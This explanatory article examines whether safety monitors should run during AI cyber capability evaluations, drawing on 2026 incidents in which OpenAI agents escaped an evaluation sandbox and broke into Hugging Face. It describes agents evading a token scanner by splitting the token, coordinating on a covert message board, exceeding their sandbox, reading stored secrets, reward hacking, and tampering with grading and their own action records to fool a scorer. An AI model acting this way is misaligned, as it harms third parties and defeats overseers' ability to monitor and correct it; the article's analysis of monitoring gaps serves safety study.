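# Should safety monitors run during AI capability and cybersecurity evaluations?

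## What is a capability evaluation, and which safeguards can surround it?

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it can break into computer systems, among other things. The developer sets up a practice target, gives the model tools and tells it to break in. The developer also removes much of what would make the model refuse, since refusals would hide what it can do. The model then works through many steps on its own, writing out its reasoning as it goes. Someone has to decide whether a monitor reads that reasoning during the test or the reasoning is only logged. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no such monitor running in July 2026, when its models escaped a test of this kind and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

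A test like this is a *capability evaluation*, which measures what a model can do at its best. Developers also test what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several tests of this kind, including whether an agent (a model that acts through tools) bypasses an explicit denial and whether it hides from the user an obstacle that kept it from finishing. A refusal is a finding in a test of tendency, but it leaves a gap in the data of a capability evaluation because the tester cannot tell whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried.

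*Elicitation* is the effort to close that gap, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability and not a refusal or a poor set-up. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes two common methods. OpenAI ran its cyber tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, and on some attempts it let the models write far more reasoning than its products allow. Even with thorough elicitation, a successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure, a better prompt or a longer attempt might still have worked. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

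The result of a capability evaluation can determine which safeguards a developer must apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model reaches the framework's High level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied this rule after judging on August 7, 2026 that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company extended its monitoring requirement from Astra's training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. Other developers have similar policies.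 A 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists nine companies whose safety policies contain capability thresholds.

### How a capture-the-flag task works

A *cyber evaluation* is a capability evaluation in which the model must find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Many cyber evaluations take the form of capture the flag, an exercise that human security specialists also train on. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one up. In the prompt, Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario (in one, Claude plays an employee of a made-up company and attacks its internal systems) and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model must break into that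 machine and retrieve the flag, but the prompt doesn't specify a method.

The model then works in a loop. It writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a scan for machines that accept connections. The *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, executes the command and returns the output. The model reasons about the output and issues another command. The loop ends when the model submits a flag or uses up its allowance. A short script can score the attempt by comparing the submitted text with the real flag. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *run*, and the full record of its reasoning and actions is the *transcript*.

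Because the script checks only the flag, a developer can complete a table of scores without reading any transcripts. There are also far too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and later added benchmarks in which the model must find new vulnerabilities. When it reviewed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check. ExploitGym, the evaluation from which OpenAI's models escaped, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI ran many attempts at them.

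Every test also has a *scope*, meaning the targets, actions and networks it permits. A developer can state the scope in the prompt, enforce it through the network, or do both, but the stated and enforced scopes may not match. In the evaluations Anthropic described, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. When instructions are this open, the model has to infer the scope from its surroundings.

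### The layers around the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts developers' safeguards into those that limit a model's capabilities, those that align its behaviour, those that detect and intervene, and those that control access. That grouping suits a released product, but for a test it is more useful to ask whether each safeguard changes how the model behaves, blocks something, or only observes. The last column of the table gives the state of each safeguard in the cyber evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote up in the summer of 2026, before either company changed its practice.

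| Layer | What it is | Effect on a run | State in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and respect limits | Changes behaviour | On at Anthropic |
| System prompt and harness | Standing instructions to the model, and the software that runs its tools | Changes behaviour | Lightweight research versions at OpenAI |
| Blocking classifier | A program that reads inputs or outputs and stops prohibited ones | Blocks | Off at both |
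| Action review | A second model that checks a risky command before it runs | Blocks, or asks a person | Off at OpenAI |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | A second model that reads the reasoning, usually with the actions | Observes; blocks only if someone connects it to a stop | Off at OpenAI; no live reading of logs at Anthropic |
| Network and host monitoring | Sensors on traffic, logins and machines | Observes | On at OpenAI |
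| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment | Blocks, by limiting what the model can reach | On at both |

Safety training is built into the model, so a tester cannot switch it off, and the developer needs a separate version to test without it. Anthropic calls such versions "helpful-only" and sometimes tests with them, though the runs it described in July 2026 used models with their ordinary safety training.

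The system prompt and harness can change a model's behaviour considerably. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a system prompt that encourages the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure far less often with the Codex prompt and harness than with the plainer ones it uses for research.

Blocking classifiers and action review intervene at different points. A classifier checks the request or the answer, and a cyber evaluation assigns the kind of task it is designed to block. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Action review checks one step at a time. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, another model examines each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs, then either blocks it or asks the user. A reviewer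 given the evaluation's scope could in principle allow an attack on the practice target and block the same attack on a third party's server, which a classifier for hacking requests cannot do.

The sandbox has to let the model work while containing it. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each run its own container, a walled-off software environment with tools such as a command line and Python, and controlled the network boundary separately. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI provided an internal mirror of the public package registries so that containers didn't have to contact those registries directly. The model can reach every such service and can therefore attack it. OpenAI has since required high-risk workloads to run in virtual machines (simulated computers more strongly isolated from the host) behind two separate layers of network isolation.

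The sandbox is the main safeguard during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns sandbox containment to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse to public release. How strong the sandbox needs to be depends on how well the model can attack it, which the developer does not yet know and is running the test to find out.

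Network and host monitoring records activity on the machines, such as unusual traffic, new administrator accounts, and processes that gain privileges they should not have. It records little about why that activity happened. A port scan, which is suspicious in most workloads, may be a sensible first step in a cyber evaluation.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

A reasoning model works through a task in text before and between its actions. This text is called the *chain of thought* (CoT), and if the reasons behind an action appear anywhere, they appear there. A *CoT monitor* is a second model that reads the CoT, usually with the actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour.

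OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a simple monitor. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, was given a short prompt and access to a stronger model's reasoning, intermediate actions and final output during coding tasks. The stronger model had to complete a partly written program so that all the program's tests passed. In one example, it wrote that it could define a function that skips every test, then added that function to the code. This is *reward hacking*, getting a task marked as solved in a way its designers did not intend. GPT-4o was very successful at flagging such attempts, much more so than a monitor that saw only the actions.

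Having a large model read every word from every agent would be expensive, so OpenAI now monitors them in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the stages, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the details. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity instead of reading text. OpenAI tunes the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and a random 5% of the activity they clear is also passed on. Next, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts, checks what the evaluation was for and reconstructs the sequence of events. For evaluations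 and other sensitive workloads, a further automated investigator compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The check on purpose is especially important in a cyber evaluation because the test is supposed to produce transcripts full of exploits. A monitor without information about the test's scope cannot distinguish a good run from a break-out.

The system produces a flag, then a written case, and, for a few cases, an alert. OpenAI says high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet that covered the same post, reports that because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier model training can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts from other workloads wait for working hours, except those for internal Codex traffic, which are turned off. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated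 that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, with wide variation between workloads.

### Passive and intervening monitors, live and after the fact

A *passive monitor* records and alerts but does not itself change the run. The model gets the same inputs, its commands execute as before, and the script scores the flag in the same way. An *intervening monitor* can block an action or end a run. The same monitoring model with the same prompt can serve as either, depending on whether its alerts are only sent to a person or automatically block the action or end the run.

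OpenAI's system has moved partway from passive monitoring to pausing runs automatically. In August 2026, a critical alert paged the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitor was still passive because a person had to stop the run. By late October, some critical alerts paused the workload automatically, and OpenAI was working on a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

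Whether a monitor can stop a run or only raise an alert affects an evaluation's score. A run that is stopped early has no natural result. The tester can count it as a failure, which may understate the model's ability, or drop it, which removes the runs in which the model went furthest. A passive monitor doesn't create this problem unless someone acts on its alert. It could still affect a run indirectly if the model recognises that it is being watched and behaves differently (one form of *evaluation awareness*), but whether this happens has to be tested and can't be inferred from how the monitor works.

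Developers also choose when to check a run. A live monitor reads the run while it is in progress, while a retrospective review covers the transcripts of finished runs. The same model can do both with much the same prompt. A retrospective review can correct a score or reveal a pattern across thousands of runs, but it happens too late to intervene in them.

Live monitors vary in how quickly they check a model's work. An activation probe can check every word fragment as the model produces it. A check that must approve a command before it runs has to be nearly as quick, because the agent waits for the answer. OpenAI's reviewing model is slower. In frontier training runs, it checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. A turn can contain many actions, and OpenAI says it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.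 The delay in a retrospective review depends on when somebody decides to look. Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, and by the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations.

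## Why are safeguards switched off for capability tests, and does the reason extend to monitoring?

OpenAI and Anthropic give the same reason for testing their models without the safeguards that ship with their products. Anthropic wants to measure what the underlying model can do, and OpenAI wants to estimate a model's maximal cyber capability. This is a sound reason to turn off blocking classifiers, but it is much less clear that it justifies leaving out a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning. In the summer of 2026, both companies had to explain why so few of their tests had such a monitor.

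### The argument for testing without safeguards

Safeguards are switched off for capability tests because a determined attacker may get around them. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to approximating the full capability that an adversary could extract from the model it plans to release. An adversary with time and a motive can keep rewording a refused request, look for a phrasing that the safety classifier misses, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without a classifier. A test that stops at the first refusal therefore measures only what an attacker who gives up easily could do.

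Under the framework, testers should therefore use the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). They should also test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant. How far they go depends on the access outsiders will have. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, for instance, testers should also try training it further, because anyone who downloads it could do the same.

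A classifier that works properly in a cyber evaluation blocks the exploits that the evaluation counts, so the better the classifier, the less we can learn about the model from its score.

A low score then leads to weak safeguards. OpenAI gives its automated tests *indicative thresholds*, which are performance levels set in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. If the scores stay below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, may conclude that the model has neither and recommend no further action. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework calls for protection against misuse before release, tighter security around the model, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI can release and use a model with a falsely low score without any of these measures.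 The group also weighs other evidence and can ask for a deeper study, but it has little reason to ask for one after a low score. A falsely high score is less harmful, because it leads the company to build safeguards it didn't need and release the model late.

The safeguards a model needs can depend on such results. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, Astra is the first model the company has placed at the Critical level, and it needs stronger safeguards as a result. Testers could hardly have discovered what Astra can do if they had let a classifier block the exploits.

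Testing with the safeguards on would also be circular, since the developer runs the test to find out which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's framework requires a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a separate Safeguards Report on how well the planned protections work. If a single test measured both, a low score might mean that the model is weak or that the classifier is strong, and the developer could not tell whether it needed the classifier.

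The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been rethinking its rules since the breach at Hugging Face. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. But it has not changed its mind about classifiers, and its report on the breach still describes cyber capability tests as running without them.

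According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also continues to give outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners models with reduced cyber safeguards, partly for accurate measurement and partly for defensive security work. Anthropic paused these evaluations after its own incidents. When it resumed them, it kept the safeguards reduced but now expected a monitor to watch the runs live.

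### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows where the argument applies and where it doesn't. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 cyber tasks when nothing blocks it, and its developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves 30 or more.

Suppose a model can solve 40 tasks in a capability test, but the developer runs the test with a classifier that blocks three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded. The model scores 10, and the developer decides that stronger safeguards are unnecessary. An attacker who later finds a way around the classifier has a model that can solve all 40.

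To recover the true score of 40 from the observed 10, the developer would have to know that the classifier let through only a quarter of the solutions to these tasks, and the way to learn that is to run the tasks without the classifier. The ten solutions that got through also wouldn't be typical, because a good classifier is most likely to stop the most dangerous work, which is the work the developer most needs to see.

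If a passive monitor replaces the classifier, it reads all 100 runs and raises an alert on, say, 12 of them. It blocks nothing, so the model scores 40 unless it detects the monitor and deliberately underperforms.

The developer could also keep the classifier running but have it log what it flags instead of blocking it. The score would return to 40, and the classifier would become a passive monitor. It would be a poor one, since it would flag nearly every run in a hacking test, but it would not distort the measurement. OpenAI did something similar after the breach, when it applied its auto-review system to recorded runs to see which actions it would have flagged.

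A monitor that can end a run falls in between. Suppose it is meant to end a run only when the model leaves the test's scope. If it makes no mistakes, it removes no legitimate solutions. If it wrongly ends two runs that would have succeeded, the score drops to 38, and the tester can use the alerts to find those two runs and review them.

### What the argument permits

The elicitation argument justifies removing whatever keeps the model from doing the assigned task, including blocking classifiers, refusals and tight limits on how long the model may reason. It is not a reason to stop monitoring what the model writes.

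OpenAI and Anthropic kept the sandbox, even though a model with unrestricted internet access could do more, because the sandbox is meant to block actions outside the task. A monitor that ends a run only when the model attacks something out of scope serves the same purpose, so it is hard to see why elicitation should rule out the monitor but not the sandbox.

Testers do lose some information when they stop a run. A model that breaks out of its sandbox and into a real company shows an ability that the assigned task may never call for, and a tester who stops it halfway won't learn how much further it would have gone. OpenAI (2026), in its first public account of the breach, took the attack as a sign that capabilities seen in testing carry over to real systems. But nobody had planned to measure that, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be the target. A tester who wants to know how a model performs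 on a live network can ask for permission and connect the model deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access in one of its tests. Such a test needs a monitor more than a sealed test does, because the sandbox no longer keeps the model off the internet.

### Classifiers off and "helpful-only"

A test's need for a monitor also depends on how far the developer has taken elicitation. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model itself, and the models in Anthropic's July incidents still had their safety training. One of them, an internal research model, worked out that a machine it had broken into belonged to a real company and stopped without any outside safeguard intervening.

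We don't know whether a helpful-only version, with no training to refuse, would have stopped in the same position. But the restraint must have come from inside the model, and safety training is the most likely source.

A test that turns off only the classifiers may understate a model's ability, because a model with its safety training intact can still refuse or hold back. Presenting the exercise as a simulation, as Anthropic's prompt did, probably makes refusals rarer. A helpful-only model gives a fuller estimate of ability but has fewer internal safeguards to keep it within bounds.

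OpenAI's models seem to have been nearer the helpful-only end, since OpenAI reported that all of them ran with reduced cyber refusals for the evaluation. A research model can also lack restraint even if nobody removed it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training when the company tests it.

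If anything, thorough elicitation strengthens the case for a monitor. Each safeguard that testers remove for the sake of the score makes them rely more on those that remain, and a passive monitor can stay on without blocking any solutions. In November 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to training. When it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring.

### OpenAI's two explanations

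OpenAI has given two explanations for the missing monitors. When it disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, 2026, it gave a brief version of the elicitation argument, writing that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the evaluation was meant to test cyber vulnerabilities.

The safeguards were those described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post from the day before about a model built to work alone for long periods. They included extra alignment training, better ways for users to inspect a session, and a monitor, which OpenAI built after seeing the model get round controls that examined one action at a time. In one case, a scanner blocked the model for using a login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions. If it finds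 signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

On its face, the July statement includes a monitor among the things OpenAI left off for the sake of the measurement. This makes some sense, because a pause interrupts the run, and an evaluation with thousands of attempts has no user waiting to restart each one. But OpenAI could have disconnected the pause and kept the alerts, so the need to avoid interruptions doesn't explain why the runs should have gone unmonitored. The same statement also lists monitoring during internal testing among the things the company needed to strengthen.

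OpenAI's August accounts give a different explanation. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads. Its technical report of August 26 said more narrowly that the effort had focused on internal coding use and not on research workloads. A shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), separates three failings that the July statement had combined or left out. The production safeguards were not applied to the evaluation, the chain-of-thought monitors did not run on it, and the sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about. The post no longer gives the test's purpose as a reason for the missing monitors.

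The two explanations can both be true if they refer to different systems. The July statement may concern the package OpenAI had built for users of its long-running model, while the August accounts concern a separate research programme for reading chains of thought. But someone who read only the July statement would think OpenAI had made a choice that the test required. According to the August accounts, OpenAI had a monitoring programme and had not extended it to these evaluations.

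The August explanation is better supported because it came after an investigation and fits what OpenAI did next. The company began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, while still running its cyber tests without blocking classifiers. By the end of October it was monitoring all its frontier evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. It could not have done this if it believed that monitoring invalidated the results.

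The August accounts don't quite agree with one another either. The technical report contrasts coding use with research workloads, but the two posts list frontier training runs, which are research, among the work OpenAI already monitored. So the programme already covered some research but not these evaluations.

OpenAI's ranking of risks may explain how this happened. It considered training and internal deployment the most dangerous because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. A cyber evaluation also combines an advanced model with tools, but the sandbox is meant to keep the model away from sensitive systems and almost all network access. The evaluation could therefore count as lower risk only while the sandbox contained the model.

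### Anthropic's account

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that the affected runs had gone ahead without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. It gave the elicitation argument as its reason for testing without its released models' safeguards. But in the same post, it listed real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

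A month later Anthropic was blunter. It had been strengthening containment and monitoring for the AI agents that its own staff use, but it wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those in outside partners' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, perhaps a few of them in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

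This admission counts against using the elicitation argument to justify leaving monitors off. Anthropic was already monitoring some high-risk evaluations live, so it can't have believed that live monitoring was incompatible with good measurement. Its coverage had gaps in much the same place as OpenAI's. Both companies had first set up monitoring where their own employees worked with agents.

Reviewing a sample is also a weak way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually identified six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. It has not published the size of its usual sample, but if reviewers drew 10% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With a 1% sample, it would be about 6%. Both figures assume that reviewers would recognise a break-in when they saw it, and they would see it only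 after it was over.

### Other possible reasons

A developer could have left monitors off for several other reasons. The table marks a reason as "stated" if the company gave it in its own explanation, and as "inferred" if it fits the facts but the company has not given it.

| Possible reason | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring went first to other uses of agents | Stated | Stated |
| Trust in the sandbox | Reliance stated, effect on monitoring inferred | Reliance stated, effect on monitoring inferred |
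| Cost in computing power or staff time | Inferred | Inferred |
| Alerts that fire on permitted hacking | Inferred | Inferred |
| Fear of teaching models to evade monitors | Inferred | Stated for training only |
| Environments belonging to outside partners | Does not apply | Stated as the largest gap |

Anthropic and OpenAI probably left monitors off mainly because they trusted their sandboxes. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI described its environment in July as highly isolated, and added in August that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Neither company has given this trust as its reason, but people who believe a model can't reach anything real have little reason to watch it closely. Anthropic acknowledged the temptation when it wrote that a test range containing only fictional scenarios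 may appear to be low-risk.

A cyber evaluation measures the same skill a model would use to break out of its sandbox. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model with High cyber ability, if it could also act on its own for long periods, might bypass the company's sandboxing or monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. By the time of the breach, the company also had an example from an internal evaluation in which the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Where earlier models had given up, its long-running model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its result on a public website.

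Anthropic's incidents required no such skill because the internet connection was open. A monitor is useful against both kinds of failure because it checks what the model is doing, however the model got out. But the warning about monitoring in OpenAI's framework still applies, and a monitor that runs on the same machines as the test may be vulnerable to the same attack.

Cost is a weak reason to leave monitoring off during evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power needed, and long cyber runs are already expensive. But OpenAI was already monitoring the large majority of its internal coding agents, and it announced the extension to evaluations within a month of disclosing the breach. A developer short of computing power could monitor its cyber evaluations first and add safer ones later.

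Staff time may have been scarcer than computing power. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's system for checking its training environments came under strain because a person had to rule on every environment the system flagged, and new ones arrived faster than people could review them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic has not claimed that the same shortage limited its monitoring of evaluations, though that would not be surprising.

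Permitted hacking makes this worse. A monitor that hasn't been given the scope of a cyber evaluation would raise alerts constantly, and staff would learn to dismiss them. One episode at OpenAI is at least consistent with this. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool detected a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may have mistaken the activity for part of the exercise, which would have been easy to do, but this is a guess.

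The remedy is to give the monitor the rules of the test, as Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do, but someone has to write down the test's scope first. The prompts in Anthropic's July incidents left the scope open, so a monitor would have had little to check the model's actions against except the statement that there was no internet access. A developer that leaves monitors off because they can't tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking may find that it hasn't defined the difference in its own test.

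Developers have a better reason to be cautious about monitors during training. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, it may learn to hide its reasoning instead of improving its behaviour. For this reason, Anthropic tries to keep its training process from acting on the chain of thought, and when it added a new classifier to its training environments in August, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. This is much less of a concern in an ordinary capability evaluation, because the model isn't learning from its score. It would become a concern again if the developer used the monitor's alerts to choose what to train on next.

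Outside partners matter only in Anthropic's case, since OpenAI ran its evaluation internally. Anthropic's three incidents all involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations and helps to run them. The two companies had misunderstood each other about whether those environments could reach the internet. A similar misunderstanding about who was watching the runs is possible, although Anthropic has not described one. A shared test divides the evidence, because the partner may hold the network logs while the developer holds the record of the model's reasoning. But Anthropic held enough of the evidence to find all three incidents within a day of starting to look, which suggests that it could have run much the same check during the tests.

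## What happened when OpenAI ran cyber evaluations without chain-of-thought monitoring?

OpenAI's staff and security tools detected signs of trouble more than six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas Anthropic learned of its own incidents only when it went looking for them. The missing chain-of-thought monitor therefore only partly explains what happened at OpenAI.

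### ExploitGym and the models that attempted it

In ExploitGym, an agent is given real software with a known vulnerability and must turn that vulnerability into a working attack. The software runs in a separate container, the target, from which the agent has to retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. These agents therefore had a much clearer scope than the models in Anthropic's July incidents.

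Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained this model to persist at hard problems and collaborate with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that OpenAI sells to the public. METR believes neither was a helpful-only model.

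OpenAI ran the evaluation without its production safeguards, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover it. OpenAI relied instead on the sandbox, network controls, and security tools that monitored for unusual traffic and logins.

The weak point was the internal package server, which ran Artifactory. The agents' separate containers all fetched software from it, and until early July many agents used the same login. An agent could find whatever another agent had left there.

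### Warnings from May to July

The problem began during training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to online documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI says it hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched at length for a workaround. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a different missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes there and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to get onto the internet.

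Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents going online without permission. In its report, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what the team did with this information. The agents kept using the server this way for another month.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the server. The port-sweep alert came the next day. Responders investigated and linked the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

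The message board is harder to explain as part of the exercise than a port sweep, because OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and no ExploitGym task requires them to communicate with each other.

The agents' traffic eventually overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, they had brought a rebuilt server online without the shared login, blocked the routes they knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

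According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But its responders had found the board more than a week earlier. The company treated the episode as a server compromise and repaired the server. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7 with the same research model and unsolvable tasks, and still nobody was reading the models' reasoning.

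### The break-in and its discovery

The repair held for less than two days before agents reached the internet again, just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC). The earliest runs that METR later reviewed had started about three hours earlier. By the evening of July 8, the agents had set up new message boards on the rebuilt server. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

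On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents found ways to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential credentials and then run the agents' own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's production systems to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production workers (processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

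In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all of which seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

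OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data.

On July 19, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. These credentials were part of what the agents would have needed to interfere with the tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to do so.

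OpenAI connected its evaluation to the break-in at Hugging Face on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It had not begun stopping the evaluation until eight days after the first confirmed execution of an agent's commands on Hugging Face's servers.

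### What the unsolved tasks did

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, even over many attempts. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to work.

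Agents that couldn't do their tasks as intended, and had large budgets left, looked for other ways. Since the tasks involved existing software, the agents naturally looked for other versions of it or for published instructions, which led them to the package server and then to one another. OpenAI hadn't planned this, but it knew that some tasks might be impossible, because ExploitGym had warned that a fraction of them were.

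According to METR, the creators put that fraction at roughly 30% to 40%, which is higher than the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Their estimate may be too high, or agents may have solved some tasks by cheating, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, and any of them could have submitted a correct flag without breaking into anything. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but the agents didn't know that. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer by tampering with the targets, the grading process or the records of their own actions, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of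 this effort.

Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent can also give up. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned reward by exploiting its environment, and that this behaviour had increased during one training run. In one case, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. By July, the model had learned that attacking this kind of obstacle could earn reward.

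### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' original chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions.

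METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated on the board, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

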